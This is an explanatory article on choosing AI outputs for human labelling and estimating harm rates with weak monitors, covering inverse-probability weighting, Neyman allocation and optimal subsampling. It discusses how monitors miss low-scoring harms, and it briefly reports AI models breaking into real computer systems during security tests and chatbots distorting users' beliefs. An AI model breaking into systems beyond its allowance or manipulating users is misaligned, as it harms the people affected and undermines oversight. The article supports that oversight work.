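# Which AI outputs to send for human labelling: importance-weighted and optimal audit sampling

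## Estimating a harm rate from a few human labels

Audit sampling of AI outputs means having people check a small part of what an AI system has produced in order to learn about the whole. A widely used chatbot produces far more text in a day than any team could read, but the company that runs it can pay people to label a few hundred or a few thousand outputs as harmful or harmless. The company also has a weak monitor, a cheap automated classifier that is often wrong. It gives every output a score, which is meant to be the probability that the output is harmful. An auditor uses the scores and the human labels to estimate the harm rate, which is the share of all logged outputs that a careful human labeller would call harmful, and to put an error bar on that estimate.

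*Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) formalizes the same problem for social-media content. A classifier scores M items, and people label a much smaller number, N, of them. Let y = 1 for an item that breaks the rules and y = 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the mean of y over all M items. The paper leaves open which N items to label, and researchers disagree on how to choose them. Some sample items with known probabilities and reweight the results, some label the most informative items and don't reweight, and some predict every label and use the human labels to correct the estimate.

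When harms are rare, the share of outputs that a monitor flags can be far from the true harm rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic, based on work at the image-sharing site Pinterest. If θ is the true rate, r the share of harmful items that a classifier flags, and f the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake, then the flagged share is rθ + f(1 − θ). An excellent classifier might have r = 90% and f = 0.1%. If θ = 0.1%, it flags 0.19% of items, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of its flags are false. Missed harms lower the estimate by only a tenth of the true rate, but false alarms can raise it much more because they come from the other 99.9% of items. Pinterest therefore uses the classifier's risk score only to influence which items enter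 the sample. A language model labels the sample, and Dobi and colleagues check its labels against those of human experts.

A very large sample does not correct errors of this kind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They estimated that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, with a 95% interval (a range built to contain the true value in 95 of 100 repeated draws) of 0.045% to 0.052%. This interval extends about 7% either side of the estimate and accounts only for chance in which conversations entered the analysis. The screen kept almost 90% of the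 conversations with any moderate or severe sign. If it lost the same share of each kind, a little over a tenth, that loss alone would shift the rate by more than the interval allows for.

Human labels have errors too. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judging whether replies in mental-health conversations were acceptable agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. The definition of the harm rate treats a careful labeller's verdict as the truth, but careful labellers disagree about some harms.

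### What counts as one unit

The same problem can have very different rates depending on whether the auditor counts messages or users. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. The rate is higher for users because someone who sends many messages is counted if even one of them shows these signs. These figures describe users' distress rather than bad replies, but the arithmetic is the same.

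The share of conversations that contain harm also depends on how the harmful outputs are clustered. Suppose 100,000 conversations contain ten outputs each, and 4,080 of the million outputs are harmful. If the harmful outputs fill whole conversations, 408 conversations (0.4%) contain harm. If no conversation has more than one harmful output, 4,080 conversations (4.1%) contain harm.

Social-media companies mostly measure harm as a share of views rather than posts. Facebook (2019) explained that content does harm when people see it, and that a few posts go viral while others get no views. Meta's *Sharing results* still defines prevalence by how often people see violating content. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar figure for YouTube, which the company estimates by sampling views and sending the videos to reviewers. The two measures can differ greatly. If a harmful post gets one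 view and a harmless post gets 999, the harm rate is 50% by posts and 0.1% by views.

A private chatbot reply normally has one reader, so the number of outputs nearly equals the number of views. From here on, we count each output once. For AI-written posts with large audiences, counting views would be better.

### An example population

An auditor with a log of 1,000,000 outputs and a budget of 1,000 labels can sort the outputs by score into three bands, which survey statisticians call strata.

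| Band | Outputs | Share harmful | Harmful outputs | Expected labels in a uniform sample | Expected harmful outputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 10 | 3 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Low | 900,000 | 0.02% | 180 | 900 | 0.18 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.408% | 4,080 | 1,000 | 4.08 |

The figures are hypothetical. A real auditor would know the size of each band and the scores in it, but would need labels to estimate the share of outputs that are harmful. We assume for now that the monitor is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the real frequency of harm. For example, every output in the middle band scores 1%, and one in a hundred of them is harmful.

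A calibrated monitor can still be a poor detector. If the company flagged every output in the high band, it would flag 1% of all outputs, about two and a half times the true harm rate. About 7,000 of those would be harmless, and the company would miss 1,080 harmful outputs in the middle and low bands, more than a quarter of all harmful outputs. The average of calibrated scores over the whole log does equal the harm rate, 0.408%, but the company needs labels to tell whether the monitor is calibrated.

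### Measuring, catching and improving

Which thousand outputs to label depends on why the company wants the labels. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has faced the same choice with tax returns for decades, and it runs separate audits for each purpose. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agency audits roughly 15,000 returns a year, chosen at random within strata, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationally. To recover money, it also audits returns with high risk scores, but it leaves those out of the national estimate.

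An auditor who only wanted to catch harmful outputs would put all 1,000 labels in the high band and find about 300 harmful outputs instead of 4. But 30% of the labelled outputs would then be harmful, more than seventy times the true rate, and the labels would provide no evidence about the other 990,000 outputs.

Anthropic ran a search of this sort in 2026, after its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then ran a cheap scan over roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This design is sensible for catching cases, but four divided by 481 million would not be a harm rate, because reviewing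 flagged transcripts gives no evidence about the 472 million that the scan did not flag.

Labels can also be used to improve the monitor. The useful labels for this purpose are those that would change the monitor, which are labels on outputs whose scores leave the verdict in doubt and on harmful outputs that scored near zero. Labelling outputs in the high band can't find any of these low-scoring harms, which is presumably one reason the IRS trains its risk score on random audits rather than on returns the score selected.

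One labelling budget has to cover whichever of these goals the company cares about. Henderson and colleagues tested the trade-off on IRS data from 2006 to 2014. Choosing the tax returns with the highest predicted yield did well on revenue but gave substantially biased population estimates. Including even a small share of random picks greatly reduced that bias.

### How far off a uniform sample is

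The simplest way to measure the harm rate is to draw 1,000 of the 1,000,000 outputs uniformly at random, label them, and divide the number found harmful by 1,000. An output's inclusion probability is the chance, fixed before the draw, that it goes to a labeller. Here it is 0.1% for every output. If the auditor instead drew 500 of the 10,000 high-band outputs, the inclusion probability in that band would be 5%.

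Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of an estimate over repeated draws. The uniform sample has none: over many draws its estimates average 0.408%. Single draws scatter around that figure, and the variance measures the scatter as the average squared distance from the average. For a uniform sample it is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the harm rate and n the number of labels:

0.00408 × 0.99592 / 1,000 = 0.00000406

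The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is the typical distance between an estimate and its average. Here it is 0.00202, or 0.202 percentage points, which is half the rate.

About 23% of draws contain two harmful outputs or fewer, and another 23% contain six or more. So nearly half of auditors who followed this correct procedure would report a rate of at most 0.2% or at least 0.6%, and about one in sixty would find no harmful outputs.

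A biased estimate can have a smaller overall error than an unbiased one. Suppose the monitor scored the middle band at 2% when the truth is 1%. Its average score over the log would be 0.498%, a bias of 0.09 percentage points, with no sampling error because the average includes every score. Root mean squared error combines both kinds of error by taking the square root of the squared bias plus the variance. For example, an estimate with a bias of 0.09 points and a standard error of 0.12 has a root mean squared error of 0.15. The miscalibrated monitor's average has a root mean squared error of 0.09, lower than the uniform sample's 0.202. However, an auditor can calculate a standard error from the sample but can't detect the bias until somebody labels enough of the middle band. Extra labels also shrink the standard error, but they don't reduce a bias unless the auditor uses them to correct it.

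The uniform sample is so imprecise because harmful outputs are rare. Its standard error, as a fraction of the harm rate, is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample. With four expected, the standard error is about half the rate. Reducing it to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 harmful outputs, which requires about 24,000 labels.

A uniform audit also gives a poor estimate of how well the monitor works. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of labels needed to estimate recall, the share of harmful items that a classifier flags, is inversely proportional to the frequency of harm. In the example, the high band holds 74% of the harmful outputs. A uniform audit would estimate that share from about four harmful outputs, with a standard error of roughly 22 percentage points.

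Replacing human labellers with a model makes it possible to measure rarer harms, but the rarest can still be missed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had unreleased OpenAI models regenerate replies to real ChatGPT conversations and used another model to grade the new replies. They used about 1.3 million conversations, enough to track misbehaviour that occurs a few dozen times per 100,000. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest that future versions oversample likely misbehaviour and then correct for the oversampling.

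### Skewing the draw

Statisticians call this importance sampling, and in AI safety the name covers two procedures that are easy to confuse. One generates new outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations to make it less safe. They sampled the altered model's replies to a given request, such as one of 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge to decide which replies are harmful. It estimates the chance that a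 model responds harmfully to a given request, not how many of a company's outputs last month were harmful.

An audit of a log starts from outputs that already exist, so the expensive part is the human labelling. Marchant and Rubinstein study this setting, where the auditor can make some items more likely to be drawn than others but can't influence the labels they receive. Correcting for the uneven draw needs no second model, because the auditor sets the inclusion probabilities and so knows them. Sampling unevenly can help a good deal. In the example, a uniform draw puts about 900 of its 1,000 labels in the low band, which holds 180 of the 4,080 harmful outputs.

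## Sampling at known probabilities and reweighting

An auditor can move labels from the low band to the high band and still estimate the harm rate of the whole log, provided they fix every output's inclusion probability before the draw and record it. Each labelled output gets a weight of one divided by its inclusion probability, so an output drawn at 5% stands for 20 outputs and one drawn at 0.05% stands for 2,000. Statisticians call this approach design-based because it relies only on the known randomness of the draw, not on a model of which outputs are harmful. Errors in the monitor's scores therefore don't bias the estimate.

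### The case for a random draw

The argument for this approach dates from a dispute about census records. In 1926 the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose which records of the 1921 census to keep before the rest were destroyed. They kept 29 of the country's 214 districts, chosen so that the sample's averages matched the national averages on seven characteristics, including the birth rate. On other characteristics, the sample's averages often agreed poorly with the national ones, and the spread of values agreed even less well.

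Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, explained that choosing districts by their birth rate gives a reliable estimate of average income only if income changes linearly with the birth rate. Neyman plotted the two for the Italian districts and found that the relationship was far from linear. But that check required data on every district, which sampling is meant to avoid collecting. Neyman therefore set a stricter standard, that a sampling method should let the statistician state an error range that holds as often as promised, "irrespectively of the unknown properties of the population studied". Random draws meet this standard, unlike hand-picked samples. The same paper named these ranges confidence intervals.

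A monitor's score is much like the Italian birth rate. The auditor has the score for every output but doesn't know exactly how it relates to harm.

Neyman applied the standard in a survey of Polish workers, which drew 1,621 of 123,383 small census districts at random within 113 strata. The matching census figures weren't out yet, so nobody could check the sample against them, but Neyman could still calculate, with a 1% chance of being wrong, that actuarial calculations from the sample would be off by no more than 4.5%. Neyman also advised drawing many small units, and compared sampling a few large ones to staking £100 on a single bet. If harmful outputs cluster, the same reasoning favours labelling 1,000 outputs from different conversations over labelling 100 whole conversations of ten outputs each.

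### The estimator and why it is unbiased

Within each of Neyman's strata, every district had the same chance of selection. In *On the Theory of Sampling from Finite Populations*, Hansen and Hurwitz (1943) let the chance differ between units and weighted each selected unit by the inverse of its selection probability. They sampled with replacement, so the same unit could be drawn more than once. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, Horvitz and Thompson (1952) extended the idea to sampling without replacement, which suits an audit because labelling the same output twice adds little.

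Suppose the log holds N outputs. Let y be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, and let π be its inclusion probability. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the harm rate is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ y/π, summed over the labelled outputs.

The proof that it is unbiased uses a device that Cornfield (1944), in *On samples from finite populations*, described. Give every output in the log an indicator I, which is 1 if the output enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is then a sum over the whole log:

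estimate = (1/N) × Σ I × y/π, summed over all N outputs.

The labels y and the probabilities π are fixed numbers, and only I changes from draw to draw. Over repeated draws, I averages π, because an output with a 5% inclusion probability enters 5% of the samples. So the estimate averages

(1/N) × Σ π × y/π = (1/N) × Σ y,

which is the harm rate. The probabilities cancel whatever the labels are. The proof assumes nothing about the monitor, and it holds even if the selection of one output affects the chances of another.

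The method requires the inclusion probability π to be above zero for every harmful output. A harmful output that can never enter the sample contributes nothing to the average, so the estimate is too low by that output's share. Auditors guard against this by setting a floor, a minimum inclusion probability for every output, whatever its score.

Suppose a log has three outputs, of which A and C are harmful and B is harmless, so the harm rate is 2/3. The auditor decides separately whether to label each output, with probability 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/4 for C. The weights are the reciprocals of these probabilities, 2, 2 and 4. There are eight possible samples, few enough to check by hand.

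| Outputs labelled | Chance of this sample | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 0 |
| A | 3/16 | 2/3 |
| B | 3/16 | 0 |
| A and B | 3/16 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/16 | 4/3 |
| A and C | 1/16 | 2 |
| B and C | 1/16 | 4/3 |
| A, B and C | 1/16 | 2 |

Multiplying each estimate by its chance and adding the results gives exactly 2/3. If B were the only harmful output, the estimate would be 2/3 in half the draws and 0 in the rest, which averages to the correct rate of 1/3.

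The table also has some strange entries. A quarter of the draws give a harm rate above 100%, and three in eight give zero.

### How much the estimate varies

The variance is easiest to derive when the auditor decides on each output independently, as in the table. The indicator I then has variance π(1 − π). Its term in the sum is I multiplied by y/π, which multiplies the variance by y²/π². Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and independent variances add:

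variance = (1/N²) × Σ y(1 − π)/π, summed over all N outputs.

In the three-output log, A contributes 1 and C contributes 3, so the variance is (1 + 3) / 3² = 4/9. The standard error is 2/3, as large as the harm rate itself. For the example population of 1,000,000 outputs with a uniform inclusion probability of 0.1%, the formula gives a variance of 4,080 × 999 / 1,000,000². The standard error is therefore 0.202 percentage points, which matches the earlier figure for a uniform sample.

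Harmless outputs add nothing to this variance. A harmful output with an inclusion probability of 5% adds 19 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.05% adds 1,999, so precision depends mostly on the harmful outputs that were unlikely to be sampled. The auditor can estimate the variance from the sample by adding up (1 − π)/π² over the labelled harmful outputs and dividing by N². This estimate doesn't require a model of harm either, but it is unreliable when the sample contains only a few harmful outputs.

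### Neyman's optimal allocation

An auditor who works with bands can fix the number of labels in each one. Call the number of outputs in a band M and the number of labels m. Every output in the band then has inclusion probability m/M, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate multiplies each band's sample rate by the band's size, adds these up and divides by N. If the auditor labels only a small part of each band, the variance is approximately

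(1/N²) × Σ M²S²/m, summed over the bands,

where S is the standard deviation of the labels within a band. For labels of 0 and 1, S is √(p(1 − p)), with p the band's harm rate.

One more label in a band reduces that band's term by about M²S²/m². If the reduction is larger in one band than in another, moving a label there lowers the total variance. The best allocation is therefore the one at which no move helps, and there MS/m is the same in every band. For a budget of n labels this gives

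m = n × MS / (the sum of MS over all bands).

This is Neyman allocation, which gives more labels to bands that are larger or whose labels vary more. In the example, it would assign 174 labels to the high band, 341 to the middle and 485 to the low, and reduce the standard error from 0.202 to about 0.083 percentage points. GUS's *Neyman allocation*, a definition from Poland's statistical office, also covers costs that differ between strata. The number of labels should then be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per label, so a band whose outputs take four times as long to read gets half as many labels as it otherwise would.

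The formula requires S, which the auditor doesn't know before labelling. For the Polish survey, the investigators estimated it from a preliminary sample of 235 districts. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can make the variance larger than it would be under proportional allocation, where each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size. He therefore recommended proportional allocation when a survey has many purposes or when nobody knows what it will measure. An auditor who wants a single harm rate and has a monitor that is at least somewhat informative has more reason to depart from it.

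Neyman also doubted that it was always wise to leave out an unpromising stratum. If workers make up 60% of the people in one group of districts and 5% in another, the second group could still contain as many workers in total, and their families could live quite differently. The same concern applies to the low band. An auditor who skipped it in the example would miss 180 of the 4,080 harmful outputs, or 4.4%, and would have no labels for estimating that loss. The monitor also failed to recognize those outputs, so they may well involve different kinds of harm from the rest.

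### Dividing by the weights instead of the log size

With independent draws, the weights in a sample rarely add up to N. In the three-output log they add up to anything from 2 to 8 when the sample isn't empty. The Hájek estimator, which the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek proposed in 1971, corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

estimate = (Σ y/π) / (Σ 1/π), both summed over the labelled outputs.

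If the auditor labels A and C, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 2 and the Hájek estimate is 6/6, or 1. The Hájek estimate can never exceed 100%, but it is slightly biased. In the three-output log it averages 0.61 instead of 0.67, leaving out the empty sample, for which it is undefined. Its root mean squared error is still lower, at 0.39 against 0.67 for Horvitz-Thompson, and the bias becomes negligible in larger samples.

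Following a standard textbook, Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, list three situations in which the Hájek version has lower variance: the values all lie close to their average, the sample size varies from draw to draw, or large values go with small inclusion probabilities. Horvitz-Thompson should do better when the values are roughly proportional to the inclusion probabilities, according to *Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2024).

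How common the outcome is also affects how the Horvitz-Thompson and Hájek estimators compare. Datta and Polson simulated samples of 100 units whose chances of observation ranged from 1% to 99% and were unrelated to the outcome. The mean squared error of Horvitz-Thompson was 4.3 times that of Hájek when the outcome occurred in 60–90% of cases, but only 1.6 times when it occurred in 10–40%.

In large samples, the Hájek variance follows from the earlier formula if (y − p)² replaces y, where p is the harm rate. Each harmful output then contributes slightly less, and each harmless one contributes a little instead of nothing. When harms are rare, the Hájek estimator has lower variance than Horvitz-Thompson if the average weight of harmful outputs is more than about half the average weight of all outputs. A useful monitor makes the weights of harmful outputs much smaller than that, so Horvitz-Thompson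 has a slight advantage. With Neyman's allocation in the example and independent draws, the Hájek standard error is about 1.5% larger than the Horvitz-Thompson one. If the auditor fixes the number of labels in each band, the weights always add up to N and the two estimators are identical.

### Basu's elephants

The best-known objection to this approach is a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu (1971, *The Circus Example*). A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. An elephant called Sambo had the average weight three years earlier, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw. They compromise by giving Sambo a 99/100 chance of selection and each of the others a 1/4,900 chance.

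They draw Sambo, as expected, and the statistician loses the job over the resulting estimate. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is Sambo's weight multiplied by 100/99. If they had drawn Jumbo, the largest elephant, the estimate would have been Jumbo's weight multiplied by 4,900.

Suppose that every elephant weighs 5 tonnes, so the herd weighs 250 tonnes. The estimate is 5.05 tonnes in 99 draws out of 100 and 24,500 tonnes in the other. The average is exactly 250 tonnes, but no single estimate is close to that.

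In the essay that contains the story, reprinted in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta, 2011), Basu proposes a test of an estimate's "face validity". The surveyor subtracts the part already measured from the estimated total and asks whether the remainder is a believable guess for everything else. If Sambo is the elephant weighed, the remainder is about 50 kilograms for the other 49 elephants.

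According to Di Zio and colleagues (2023), Basu's essay also showed, more clearly than any earlier work, that design-based inference conflicts with the likelihood principle. Under this principle, conclusions should depend on the data observed, not on other samples that chance could have produced. Once Sambo is on the scales, the owner can learn nothing about any elephant's weight from Sambo's 99% chance of selection, but the Horvitz-Thompson estimate still depends heavily on that probability.

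An auditor could make a similar mistake by giving only 10 of the 1,000 labels to the low band. Each of those labels would have a weight of 90,000. In about 998 audits out of 1,000, none of the ten labelled outputs would be harmful, and the estimate would leave out the low band's harm. In the other two, a single harmful output would add 9 percentage points to the estimate, when the true value is 0.408%.

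The usual reply is that the design was at fault. Sambo's inclusion probability was 4,851 times that of any other elephant, although Sambo was of average weight. The statistician could have used the old weights to calculate the plan's standard error before the draw. If every elephant weighs 5 tonnes, the standard error is about 2,400 tonnes, nearly ten times the weight of the herd. If the selection probabilities had been proportional to the old weights, the estimate would have been the herd's old total multiplied by the ratio of the selected elephant's new weight to its old weight. This estimate is exact if all the elephants grew by the same proportion.

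Datta and Polson recount that Hájek responded by changing the estimator to a ratio that also uses a known quantity related to the one of interest, such as the elephants' old weights. When only one elephant is weighed, its selection probability cancels out of this ratio. Even under the absurd plan, the owner's estimate is then 50 times Sambo's weight, or the herd's old total weight multiplied by the ratio of Jumbo's current weight to its old weight.

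Both repairs require a good estimate of each unit's size before the draw. The next example in DasGupta's reprint covers surveys that draw units with probability proportional to a recorded size, assuming that the quantity of interest is nearly proportional to it. Basu asks what the surveyor should do if the sample shows that this assumption was badly wrong. His immediate target is an estimator that relies heavily on the last unit drawn, but the question also applies to any auditor who trusted a monitor. When a harmful output with a score near zero turns up in the sample, its weight is already fixed and may dominate the estimate.

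A floor on the sampling probabilities limits this damage but can't remove it. With a floor of 0.05%, no weight exceeds 2,000, so one unexpected harmful output can add at most 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. That is still half of the true rate in the example, and the floor alone uses about 500 of the 1,000 labels. The reply about design answers the elephant example, because no competent auditor would choose such probabilities, but it only partly answers cases where the monitor is wrong in ways that nobody could have known beforehand. The estimate is then still unbiased over repeated draws, but the auditor has only one draw, and the estimate from it may be very imprecise.

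### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has used this approach every day for more than a year, across several policy areas. Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that go to violating content, so an item's chance of selection depends on its views as well as its risk score. Its sampling weight, which sets how likely the item is to enter the sample, is

sampling weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε).

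The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect an item's chance of being sampled, and Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. The small constant ε acts as a floor. New items that have no score yet get a substitute score, such as the day's median, so they can enter the sample. An auditor who counts each output once would set ν to 0, which removes views from the formula.

The system draws the sample in one pass through the day's items. For each item, it generates a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −log(U) divided by the sampling weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, which tend to be those with large sampling weights. It never has to store more than the sample, even though a day's log can contain tens of millions of items. The Hájek estimator then divides the reweighted views of violating items by the reweighted views of all sampled items.

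The same sample also gives separate rates by country, part of the app and age of content. The Italian census sample couldn't do this reliably, because Gini and Galvani balanced it only on the characteristics they chose in advance.

The language model does the bulk labelling using a policy description that human specialists have reviewed. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority votes of three human reviewers. After launch, it sends a random part of each sample to people. Because the model supplies the bulk labels, the proof of unbiasedness applies to the share of views that the model would label as violating. Using the result to estimate the share that people would label as violating relies on these checks and on any correction for label errors.

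Pinterest compared a year of daily draws that used risk scores with draws that used views alone, at the same number of labels. Using the scores multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The company keeps the actual rates confidential. These factors don't measure how much the error bars shrank.

Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, and repeatedly drew samples of 10,000 with different values of γ. Raising γ from 0, which ignores the scores, to 1 increased the share of violating items in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. An auditor who ignored the scores would need about 3.4 times as many labels to get an interval that narrow. Setting γ = 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, violating items made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times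 as wide as at γ = 1.

A high exponent γ exaggerates differences between scores. With equal views, an item that scores 0.8 is 4 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.2 if γ = 1, and 256 times as likely if γ = 4. Violating items with low scores then appear rarely and with very large weights. Pinterest checks for this using the effective sample size. To calculate it, multiply each item's weight by its views, then divide the square of the sum of these products by the sum of their squares. The result equals the number of labels when all the products are the same and falls as a few dominate the sum. At γ = 4 it was about 1% of the actual sample size. The simulation used a floor of only one in a million, and a higher floor would have limited the largest weights. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violating items.

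They also tested what happens when the scores get worse. With γ = 1, they kept the true labels fixed and made the scores of violating and harmless items overlap more. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate throughout, as the proof implies. The interval widened by 27% under moderate drift and by 63% under severe drift, and recovering the lost precision in the severe case would take about 2.7 times as many labels. The effective sample size hardly changed, so monitoring it would not have revealed the drift, but the share of violating items in the sample fell noticeably, from 1.9% to 0.8%.

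Even the severe case was fairly mild, because violating items still scored higher on average (0.5) than harmless ones (about 0.29). The test doesn't cover a new kind of violation that scores near zero, which would reduce precision far more.

With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy area, Pinterest can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5–6.5% in the average rate. Dobi and colleagues report that at this scale, day-to-day swings in many policy areas come more from inconsistent labelling decisions and shifts in what people post than from sampling error.

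## Choosing informative outputs and dropping the weights

Inverse weighting gives the smallest weights to the outputs the auditor most wanted labelled. With Neyman's allocation in the example, each label has a weight of about 57 in the high band and about 1,860 in the low band. Some statisticians who work on optimal subsampling, which means choosing the data points that carry the most information about a model, think this wastes information. They fit the model with every label weighted equally. They usually want to estimate the model's coefficients, and their result may not carry over to estimating a harm rate.

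### Logistic regression

The standard model for a yes-or-no label is logistic regression. If an output has probability p of being harmful, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. The model assumes that the log-odds equal a constant plus a coefficient times each of the output's features, such as its length, its topic or the monitor's score:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

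Fitting the model means finding the coefficients β that make the observed labels most probable. For each labelled output, software takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual label. It then searches for the coefficients that maximize the sum of these logarithms. A weighted fit multiplies each logarithm by the output's weight before summing.

Suppose the only feature is the log-odds of the monitor's score. If the monitor is calibrated, β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 1. If its scores are too extreme, β₁ is below 1. A company could use such a model to correct its monitor's scores, or add other features to learn which topics are associated with harm.

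### A pilot sample, then the main sample

Wang, Wang and Xiong (2022), in *Unweighted estimation based on optimal sample under measurement constraints*, consider data whose features are cheap and whose labels are expensive. One of their examples is superconductors: a material's chemical formula is easy to record, but someone has to make the material to measure the temperature at which it superconducts. Applied to an audit, their method has five steps:

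1. Draw a small pilot sample uniformly at random and label it.
2. Fit the model to the pilot to get rough coefficients.
3. Use these to calculate a sampling probability for every output in the log.
4. Draw the main sample with those probabilities and label it.
5. Fit the model to the main sample without weights.

For logistic regression, the sampling probabilities in step 3 follow

sampling probability ∝ √(p(1 − p)) × ‖Φ⁻¹x‖.

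Here x is the vector of the output's features, with a 1 in front for the constant, and p is the pilot's estimate of the chance that the output is harmful. The matrix Φ is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the log, and it measures how much information the log holds about the coefficients. The double bars mean the length of a vector.

The square root is the standard deviation of the label, so it is largest for outputs whose two possible labels are equally likely. The length ‖Φ⁻¹x‖ is how far the coefficients would move per unit of difference between the label and its expected value. The product is therefore the typical shift in the coefficients that one more label would cause. The formula requires no labels beyond those in the pilot, so an auditor can apply it to the whole log.

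If ‖Φ⁻¹x‖ were the same for every output, the probabilities would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is Neyman's allocation. In the example population, with the log-odds of the score as the only feature and a perfect pilot, the formula would assign about 196 of 1,000 labels to the high band, 100 to the middle and 704 to the low. The middle band got 341 under Neyman's allocation. The factor ‖Φ⁻¹x‖ lowers its share because points near the centre of a line help less in estimating its slope than points at the ends.

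Wang and colleagues used pilots of 500 in simulations where at least half of the labels were ones. Harms are much rarer in the example log, so a uniform pilot of 500 would contain about two harmful outputs, which is too few to fit even one coefficient well. An auditor could instead use the monitor's scores as rough values of p. Poor values would make the choice of outputs less efficient, but they wouldn't bias the final fit if the model is right, because the selection would still depend only on features.

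### The case against weights

Zhang and colleagues derived these sampling probabilities in 2021 for a fit with inverse weights. Wang and colleagues kept the probabilities and changed only the fit. They object that informative outputs get high sampling probabilities, so inverse weighting reduces their influence.

A model with a single coefficient shows the cost. Let t = p(1 − p)x² be the information that one labelled output carries about the coefficient, and let w be its weight. In large samples, the variances of the two fits, given which outputs are in the sample, are

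weighted: Σw²t / (Σwt)²

unweighted: 1 / Σt

with all sums over the labelled outputs. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (Σwt)² is never more than Σw²t × Σt. The weighted variance is therefore never the smaller one, and the two are equal only when all the weights are. For example, if every label carries the same information but half have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 9, the weighted variance is 1.64 times the unweighted one.

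Wang and colleagues proved the general version for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, ordinary linear regression and Poisson regression (a model for counts). They split the variance of each fit into two parts. The first comes from sampling the log, and it is at least as large for the weighted fit as for the unweighted fit, for every coefficient and every combination of coefficients. The second comes from chance in the log itself, which the model treats as a random draw from a wider population. This part is at least as large for the unweighted fit, but it is a small fraction of the total variance when the sample is a small share of the log, as it is in an audit.

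In the example population, with the 196, 100 and 704 labels above, the sum of the two coefficients' variances is about 1.4 times as large for the weighted fit as for the unweighted one. This ratio comes from large-sample formulas. With 1,000 labels, only about one of the 804 outside the high band would be harmful, so both fits would be less precise than the formulas suggest.

### Why the unweighted fit can be right

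An unweighted average of the labels in this sample would be badly wrong because the sample contains far too many outputs from the high band. A regression can avoid this bias because it estimates the chance of harm at given values of the features. One in a hundred middle-band outputs is harmful whether the auditor labels 100 of them or 10,000. If the selection depends only on features in the model, it changes how often each feature value appears in the sample but not the share of harmful outputs at that value. The fit is then consistent, meaning that its coefficients converge to the true ones as the number of labels grows.

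The proof has several conditions. The features must not take extreme values too often. The pilot must be small compared with the square root of the log's size (1,000 for a log of a million outputs), unless the auditor leaves the pilot outputs out of the main draw. The most demanding condition is that the model must be correct, meaning that the true log-odds follow the formula for some set of coefficients.

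If the model is wrong, the weighted and unweighted fits usually converge to different answers. Suppose a feature x takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the average outcome is x² (0, 1 and 4). The best straight line through all the data has a slope of 2. If nearly all of the sample comes from x = 1 and x = 2, the unweighted fit has a slope of about 3. The weighted slope still converges to 2, because the weights restore the proportions of the full data. Wang and colleagues say that under a wrong model it is hard to tell which fit is more efficient, because nobody knows which of the two limits is closer to the truth. That is reasonable when the goal is to estimate a true coefficient, but an auditor may instead want the line that best describes this particular log, which is what the weighted fit estimates.

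### What the simulations found

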